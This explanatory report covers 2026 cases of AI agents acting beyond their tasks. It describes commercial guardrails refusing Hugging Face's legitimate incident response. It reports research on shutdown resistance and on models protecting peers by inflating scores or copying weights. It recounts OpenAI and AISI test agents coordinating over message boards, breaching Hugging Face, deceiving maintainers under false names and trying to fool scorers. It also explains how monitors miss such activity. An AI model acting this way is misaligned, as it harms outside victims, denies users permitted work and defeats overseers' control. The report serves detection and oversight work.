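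Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. It said that once it has delivered a model for the department's systems, it cannot access the model, change it, turn it off or see what users type. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test before operational use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

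In a second declaration a week later, Michael left out the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only updates. Government lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might supply a secretly subverted new version. This is harder to disprove than the original claim. An agency can guard against a remote shutdown by keeping the model on hardware that the supplier cannot reach, but tests may miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. However, any supplier could subvert an update, and the department still had to explain why it feared Anthropic in particular.

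Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no good explanation. On 27 August she ruled that the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, was unlawful. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read it as dealing with covert acts and hacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence against a real fear of sabotage included an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote about their contract negotiations, "I think we are very close here."

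Anthropic lost its challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), by two votes to one in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law has a broader definition, which covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

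Katsas counted Anthropic's ordinary safety training as manipulation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called such manipulation a "certainty" because the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses, though he accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority therefore did not need the abandoned claim about control after deployment.

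The two courts also gave different weight to the past refusals. Lin treated the CDC episode as a problem that Anthropic had solved. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found the department's fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The department had said that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, too, requires malicious intent.

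As of 20 November 2026, the case was still open. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the FASCSA designation is in force, and a permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

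### Fear of the supplier and fear of the model

A government may fear that people at its supplier will deliberately withhold or change a service, or that the model will refuse at a bad moment even though nobody at the company wants it to. Michael's memorandum mixed the two fears, describing both a hostile company and a "black box" whose behaviour might drift. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges did the same at a hearing in May, suggesting that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor could together justify the designation.

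Refusals caused by a supplier and refusals caused by a model's training need different remedies. To protect itself against a supplier, a department can hold its own copy of the weights, refuse automatic updates and write penalties into the contract. These measures don't help if the copy on its own servers declines to plan an evacuation because the request resembles something it was trained to avoid. The department would need to have tested the model on such requests beforehand or have a substitute ready.

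The government can drop a company it distrusts by changing supplier, but the replacement model will also refuse some requests. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company, which Lin found was based mainly on the company's public criticism.

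The appeals court's reading of FASCSA treats a trained refusal as the supplier's own act, which narrows the gap between the two fears. This makes sense where the supplier intended and announced the refusal, but it is less convincing for refusals that surprise the supplier too, the ones a department can't negotiate away in advance. The reading could also apply to any company that trains a model to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues in its petition that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

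### Refusals during Hugging Face's response

In July 2026 several AI services refused the same urgent work. OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face that month, and the company wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Its staff first tried leading models from commercial providers. To get a useful answer, they had to submit the attackers' commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests.

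Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders turned to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the credentials inside the company.

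These refusals can be explained without coordination between the models, because each provider had a reason to block hacking material and the log was full of it. But the effect on Hugging Face was what a government would fear from a mass refusal. The services failed when the company needed them most, and trying another leading commercial provider did not solve the problem. Two suppliers with similar safety rules are poor backups for each other on work that those rules restrict. Hugging Face did not name the providers or report how many requests they blocked, so the episode does not show how common such refusals are.

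The attacking models also worked without the restrictions that stopped the defenders, because OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on its own agents to test their hacking ability. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security says that no leading provider offered genuine responders a verified way past the guardrails. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but that helps one company after the incident. A government computer emergency team would want the same access before an incident. It would also want its own model, already tested, as Hugging Face recommends to other defenders.

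### Overworked agents and collective rights

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in early 2026 by three economists from Stanford, Chicago and Swinburne, describes an experiment that seemed to show AI workers turning against their employers. In each of 3,680 sessions, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro) played "Worker C" on a team of four and summarised a technical document. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick approval. The other half went through five or six rounds of revision in which a manager rejected adequate work and said only that it did not fully meet the requirements.

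The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether the agent was told that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, each agent answered a survey about politics and work on a scale from 1 to 7. Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system, though the average shift was only about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered medium to large. Sonnet was also the only model to become noticeably more supportive of labour unions. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference.

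The reports of agents leaving messages for one another come from a smaller follow-up. The researchers asked each agent to write a short note for a future instance of itself, then gave the notes to new agents with easy work. The new agents' answers still shifted toward those of the overworked agents. This result fits the previous section's account of how stored text can carry influence between agents. The setup also resembles how companies use agents, since many now let them save lessons from one task for the next.

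An opinion piece in Mint says the agents "passed messages to other agents about their struggles", but omits that the researchers had asked for the notes. The notes nearly always discussed the working conditions but rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro recalled "the feeling of having no voice" but ended by advising the reader to "simply execute the task as given". A ministry's agents would still summarise its documents if they left each other notes like this.

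The experiment measured what agents wrote about unions and fairness but did not test whether they would decline work. The researchers say that agents with such attitudes may be more likely to shirk or sabotage tasks, but leave this for later studies. They also found clear signs in some of the writing that the models recognised they were in a study.

### Role-play and artefacts of the prompt

Critics reply that the overworked agents were playing a part. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about bad jobs, so a prompt about a worker with an unreasonable boss can lead them to produce a similar story. The researchers largely accept this, saying that the agents were "roleplaying" in a sense but that the consequences may be the same. For example, an agent playing a resentful clerk could still reject a real insurance claim.

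The reply weakens predictions about other settings more than it weakens the result itself. If the effect depends on a prompt that casts the model as a mistreated employee, an agency could avoid it by leaving that character out. The study gives some reason to doubt this, because the repeated rejections mattered while the manager's rudeness had little effect. A badly designed workflow can easily reject the same document six times without anyone intending mistreatment.

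Tests of shutdown resistance show more clearly how much the prompt matters. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 7.

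Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same kind of test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the models resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish the problems and did not know which instruction took priority, not because they were trying to preserve themselves. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting. If they are right, an operator can prevent this kind of resistance with a clear instruction, though Palisade's 7 runs suggest that an instruction that seems clear to its author may not be enough. Both studies used models from 2025, and their numbers may not hold for current ones.

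Experiments on models that protect other models are more directly relevant to joint refusal. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if completed honestly. In one task, a model had to assess another model's work, and a low score would mean that the other model was removed. Some models inflated the score, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere, although nobody had told them to protect it.

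An agency that uses one model to supervise another should take this seriously, because the supervisor might shield a faulty system. But the researchers built the scenarios to put the other model's survival at stake, and stories about loyal machines are common in the text that models learn from. A model that protects another is also acting alone unless the other responds. To show joint refusal, an experiment would have to give many agents real work, let some decline it, and test whether seeing or expecting those refusals made the rest decline more often.

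### Whether coordinated refusal has happened

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, outside experiments, of AI systems refusing work together. The closest thing is agents talking about resistance. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of posts on an open social network for AI agents, reproduces an exchange in which one agent complains that humans treat its kind as a resource. Another replies on behalf of the "CAP Union" (Collective of Autonomous Processors) and demands a "Right to Idle". The agents echo each other's language, but the exchange doesn't show any of them turning down a task, and an agent's owner can prompt it to write in this style.

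The refusals that disrupted work have simpler explanations than coordination. The CDC was using a version of Claude with restrictions meant for the public, and Hugging Face's requests triggered the providers' filters because they resembled an attack. Federal agencies stopped using Claude in February because the president ordered them to. Coordination may still have gone unrecognised, since an agency that sees only its own refusals cannot tell whether AI agents elsewhere influenced them.

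## Two cases in 2026 of AI agents acting together

Joint action by AI agents is better documented than joint refusal. Agents acted together without permission in at least two cyber tests in July 2026. One, at OpenAI, ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The other was much smaller and took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Both tests measured how well agents could hack with the usual safeguards switched off.

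### The first message board

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. During a training run on 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach from its sandbox. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have it, so it left a note in Artifactory, a software store OpenAI ran to let agents install packages without going online. The note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents came across notes like this one, and over time they added their own. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents did not have to break in because the company had given them a shared login.

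By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to get onto the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the store as a message board during a cyber test. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

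### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The test's creators estimate that an unintended flaw makes 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible to pass honestly, because the known weakness offers no way to reach the flag.

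Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same software store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Unknown to PHASEONE10841, other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so separate copies had come up with the same idea independently.

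Within an hour, one agent had worked out how the test probably generated its flags, and another later confirmed it. Any agent could now produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without breaking in. Most of what they did next was an effort to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags.

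On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left. This successor began to organise the others. The same day, agents took over a cloud computer rented by a customer of the company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet.

PHASEONE10841 had also spotted a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help, and had asked on the board about logins. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server return private data. A second agent confirmed the flaw and posted the method, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers. They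 also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

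### How the agents organised themselves

The successor reasoned that it should delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 20 per cent of all those on the board on 9 July. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the successor. Most of this work aimed to satisfy the imagined check by swapping in easier target programs, altering records or tampering with the scoring.

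By 11 July, the successor's share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent, and JAN183411 and others were directing the attack on Hugging Face. The group could change leaders easily because much of what a new leader needed was already on the board.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and jobs. An agent could own one, and others could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent a risky step. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and the only agent allowed to write to it did not answer. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had dealt with an earlier gap, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. The rules failed at other times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a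 HOLD.

On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one reader seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which probably helped them act together. They often understood terse messages that an outsider could not follow, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents shared a model and had similar tasks. Two agents independently thought of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart, before others copied it. The agents' similarity was a common cause of the same inventions appearing in different places, and the inventions then spread through the board.

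Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. Early on, one agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its own system and promised to report back, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Later the successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left.

Recruiters could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the volunteer weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the group and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". Wijk and colleagues did not confirm whether the volunteer went through with the experiment.

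In the peer-preservation experiments, models tried to keep other models running. Here agents did almost the reverse, urging one another to accept the end of a run if the group would learn from it. (Ending a run deletes nothing from the model's weights.) Agent 49903 proposed that agents leave behind small programs to report on the scoring after their runs had ended. Several others tried this at some risk to their own tasks, but minutes before its own submission, 49903 decided that the risk was too high and deleted its program.

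One of these programs sent back the beginning of the exact command that launched the scorer. A single agent could not have both learned this and used it, because its run ends when it submits. But by 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

### What the agents wanted

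Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents did. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely, so only large differences in how often the reasons appeared mean much.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
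| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so a chain of command does not explain why they rushed to join. Nearly all of them already had the same goal, and they learned from the board about a new place to pursue it.

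In both OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues, the agents were trying to get a passing mark. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, writing that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the agents' efforts to understand the scorer, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. In their analysis, understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30 per cent.

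Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines.

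The limits that agents respected were sometimes inconsistent. One agent had found email credentials on the hijacked cloud computer and asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The first agent obeyed, even though the group had broken into the computer it was using.

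No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. They reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell, and some posted their concerns on the message board as if it were the proper authority.

Some agents also ran small tests in which they falsified parts of their own records, to prepare a way of fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents reasoned very little about hiding from people, though agents did give innocent-looking descriptions to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face.

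### The UK institute's case

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

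No agent had escaped from its sandbox, although Scientific American headlined its article on the case *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The legal news service Out-Law points out that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to a timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent seems to have picked the project by mistake, believing it was connected to the test. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then planned to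 post support from a second account a few minutes later so that the support would look independent. A maintainer refused the code.

Willison describes the second account as a second agent, but the passage he quotes from AISI's report attributes both accounts to the same agent. Anyone following the discussion would have seen two reviewers agreeing with each other, although one agent wrote both sets of comments. Counting accounts is therefore an unreliable way to tell how many agents are working together.

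Agents did cooperate elsewhere in the test. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files that it had left there, and later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* calls this a swarm and reports that Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and 33 releases in one run. These figures do not show how many other agents used that material.

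### How the two cases compare

The UK agents' messages resemble the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May more than the board they ran in July. A UK agent posted an offer where others might find it, and later agents used what they found. In July, OpenAI's agents held long exchanges, often replying within minutes, and addressed about 25,000 messages to particular agents or groups. AISI's account of the UK case mentions no coordinators or assignments. Since OpenAI's agents went from single notes to organised teams in about two months, the UK case may show an early stage of the same behaviour. But OpenAI's agents were also far more numerous and had much longer to run.

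In both cases, what the agents made outlasted them. In the OpenAI case, a new set of agents found the message board after 13 July and adopted the signing scheme. In the UK case, the accounts and files remained available to later agents on GitHub, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left. Individual agents also kept going for long periods. The one that targeted the open-source project continued for more than a day, and some of OpenAI's ran for several days.

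The two cases differ most in concealment. The UK agent, acting largely by itself, carried out the most elaborate deception of humans in either case. It lied to people, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. OpenAI's agents put most of their effort into deceiving a scorer and getting past automated security checks, and the 700 attackers discussed their plans on a board that any of them could read. Investigators looking for joint action could miss such a group if they look only for secrecy.

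### Flawed tests or a disposition to collude

One reading is that the testers caused this themselves. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared store that did not keep them apart, and it let a test continue after staff had seen the message board. AISI switched off safeguards and gave the agents internet access with no rules for using it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. Willison finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. OpenAI calls its agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests, and the computer scientist Vishal Misra takes a similar view.

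The flaws in the tests explain why the agents looked for another way and how they could reach each other, but they do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. AISI states that in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Five of its seven models did not behave this way at all. Those models may have been less capable, or may have happened to receive better instructions, but the difference suggests that the model matters as well as the test. At OpenAI, agents built a new message board about a day after testing resumed, although the company had wiped the old one and tightened access to the store. A wish to pass the test does not explain why some agents then gave up their own chance of passing to help others.

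Training may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI notes that its research model was still in training during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, so the model may have learned that looking for other agents is useful. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If the habit came from training, repairing ExploitGym would not remove it, and the model would carry it into other work. But OpenAI's training cannot explain why Mythos 5, a different company's model, also left messages for other agents.

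"Collusion", in the sense of secretly working together against the people in charge, still claims more than the evidence supports. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, but most of them had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of all those OpenAI launched, and nobody knows what the rest would have done. Nearly all the agents on the board also had the same goal, so the case provides little evidence about whether agents would cooperate if their tasks conflicted.

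The two cases support the narrower conclusion that some current models will readily help other agents towards a shared goal and will go past limits they have recognised, particularly when they believe they cannot reach the goal by permitted means. Researchers could test how much depends on that belief by giving the same models solvable tasks and a way to communicate, then checking whether they still break the rules together. They cannot easily do this with the model that matters most, because OpenAI deactivated it after the attack and restricted access even for its own researchers.

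In both cases, the trouble came from how far the agents went to complete their tasks, not from a refusal to work. Neither case is evidence of hostility to governments. OpenAI's agents attacked a private company because they thought it might hold information about their test. AISI is part of the British government, and its agents did not attack its systems or try to break out of its sandbox. A public body could still become a target in the same way if a group of agents believed its systems held something they needed.

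## Monitoring for joint action

The agents in both cases left detailed records. OpenAI's agents wrote on a board inside the company's own software store, and AISI had a transcript of every run. But in each case, the alert that led the organisation to stop its agents came days after they had begun, from a general security tool rather than from someone reading those records as they came in.

### Signals and who can see them

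No single party sees everything that a group of agents does.

| Signal | Who can normally see it | What it revealed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network traffic | Whoever runs the machines at either end | Data leaving an AISI test machine |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | The service that accepts them | A link between OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face |
| Shared storage | Whoever runs the store | The message board at OpenAI |
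| Tool records | The agent's operator, and often the model's supplier | Breaches by Anthropic's models months earlier |
| Chains of thought | Mainly the model's supplier | Why OpenAI's agents joined the attack |
| Complaints from victims | Anyone the victim tells | The attack on Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved |

Network traffic shows that data moved but seldom shows why. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had submitted malicious code to a public project. The alert identified the machine, and the team learned what the agent was doing there from the record of the run.

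Hugging Face, the victim, uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and it found the intrusion by correlating several of those signals. It could trace the attackers' commands and list the logins they had taken, but when it published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack.

Chains of thought are the hardest signal for outsiders to obtain. Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning.

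### Why watching one agent misses a group

On the evening of 11 July, an agent in one of OpenAI's tests read four files in a public dataset. Anyone who looked only at that run could have mistaken this for an ordinary download. OpenAI later established that the files contained data other agents had extracted from Hugging Face's servers and uploaded to the dataset.

Individual agents can also show fairly little activity. Those on the July message board averaged about 58 posts each over five days, or about a dozen a day. The store received each post as a request from an agent that was allowed to make requests. A request limit low enough to catch this activity would probably also have interrupted agents that were installing software as intended.

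A group's activity is easier to see in totals. When the agents' combined traffic crashed the store on 4 July, OpenAI's responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, and they treated this as a security breach. On-call staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI already had most of the facts it needed, but they were spread among people who had not put them together.

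Monitoring that only counts events can miss a change in how serious they are. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main attacking model and measured unauthorised messages between agents. The overall rate had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

### Linking the records of several agents

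An investigator can find a group of agents by starting from one unusual object, such as a stolen password, and listing every run in which it appears. Sorting those runs by time shows which agent had the object first. Comparing their text and code shows what passed between them.

OpenAI's responders worked in roughly this way on 20 July. They had found an account on an outside storage service where agents kept tools and stolen data, and the files they had preserved from it included Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. These three matches made a common origin very likely. A single match could have been chance, since the agents had found some logins exposed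 on the internet, where other attackers could have found them too.

Repeated content can link runs that are far apart in time. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model recovered keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. This was six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so timing would not have linked the two. Exact copies of a long key are much better evidence of a link than similar wording, because instances of the same model write alike even without contact.

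Timing alone is the weakest evidence that agents acted together. OpenAI launched agents in large batches, and agents that start similar tasks together will often reach the same step in the same hour. Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct the times of messages on the board, with a small error, so it is risky to infer who influenced whom from a gap of a few seconds.

Monitors can also look first where groups are likely to form. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had not been solved by any model, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. A small monitoring team could therefore have started with long runs on unsolved tasks, though this pattern comes from one test and may not apply to office work.

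### How long detection took

The following table uses the dates in the organisations' own reports. OpenAI's times are in UTC.

| Incident | First act | Noticed | From first act to detection | From detection to containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: the first message board | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks | About 40 days, until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | 5½ hours until staff began stopping the runs |
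| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | 11 July | By 13 July | Under 3 days | Hours not published; agents shut out on 13 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | Within about 1 hour |
| Anthropic: earliest of three breaches disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months | Tests already stopped on 23 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth breach | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Run already over |

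The start and end of these intervals depend on what one counts. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent wrote the first stray file to the store on 20 April, three weeks before the first note asking for help. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and reported on 23 July that all work with that family of models had been shut down. It found one more version still in use on 29 July, so containment took ten days if it means that no related model is running.

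The alert on 19 July came from unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI, where agents in a later test were attacking the company's own systems. OpenAI learned of its part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face only because it traced that activity beyond its own systems. Hugging Face had noticed the earlier attack about a week sooner, so a victim with good monitoring can detect an attack before the organisation that runs the agents does.

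A delay of a few hours can matter a great deal. Responders began ending the runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of an underlying machine. AISI was quicker partly because it ended every related run at once, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models before it fully understood what had happened. It also had far fewer agents to stop.

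Three days still passed before the alert. AISI attributes the delay to having general security monitoring but none designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope in real time.

### Anthropic's search of past runs

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July. That day, reviewers saw signs that Claude had got online, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day, they had identified three breaches of real organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

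The three breaches involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The prompts had wrongly said there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had realised the connection was open.

The review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and a search of the missing transcripts found the January breach. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for web addresses and other signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, just under 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 17 years without a break. The search found the same four incidents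 and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic found no coordination in any of the four cases. Four different models attacked outside organisations over several months, but each run involved one instance working alone. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner had built all the tests. The open connection was a shared cause, which can make unrelated failures look planned.

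Searches like this depend on somebody having kept the transcripts, and some business customers don't want them kept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning the supplier does not store what customers send. If the monitor missed misuse at the time, the supplier would have little to search later. A government that buys on such terms should keep its own logs if it wants to search past activity.

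### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

A monitor of this kind is usually another AI model that reads an agent's chain of thought and tool records and flags anything that looks dangerous. It can catch a plan before the agent carries it out, but the agent's mistaken account of its actions can mislead the monitor.

Anthropic tested this on its first three incidents. New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have caught two and missed the one with the malicious package. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. Anthropic then showed the results of the agent's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier reasoning, and they judged 79 per cent to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its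 steps. This suggests giving one monitor the tool records without the agent's commentary, so that it assesses them independently.

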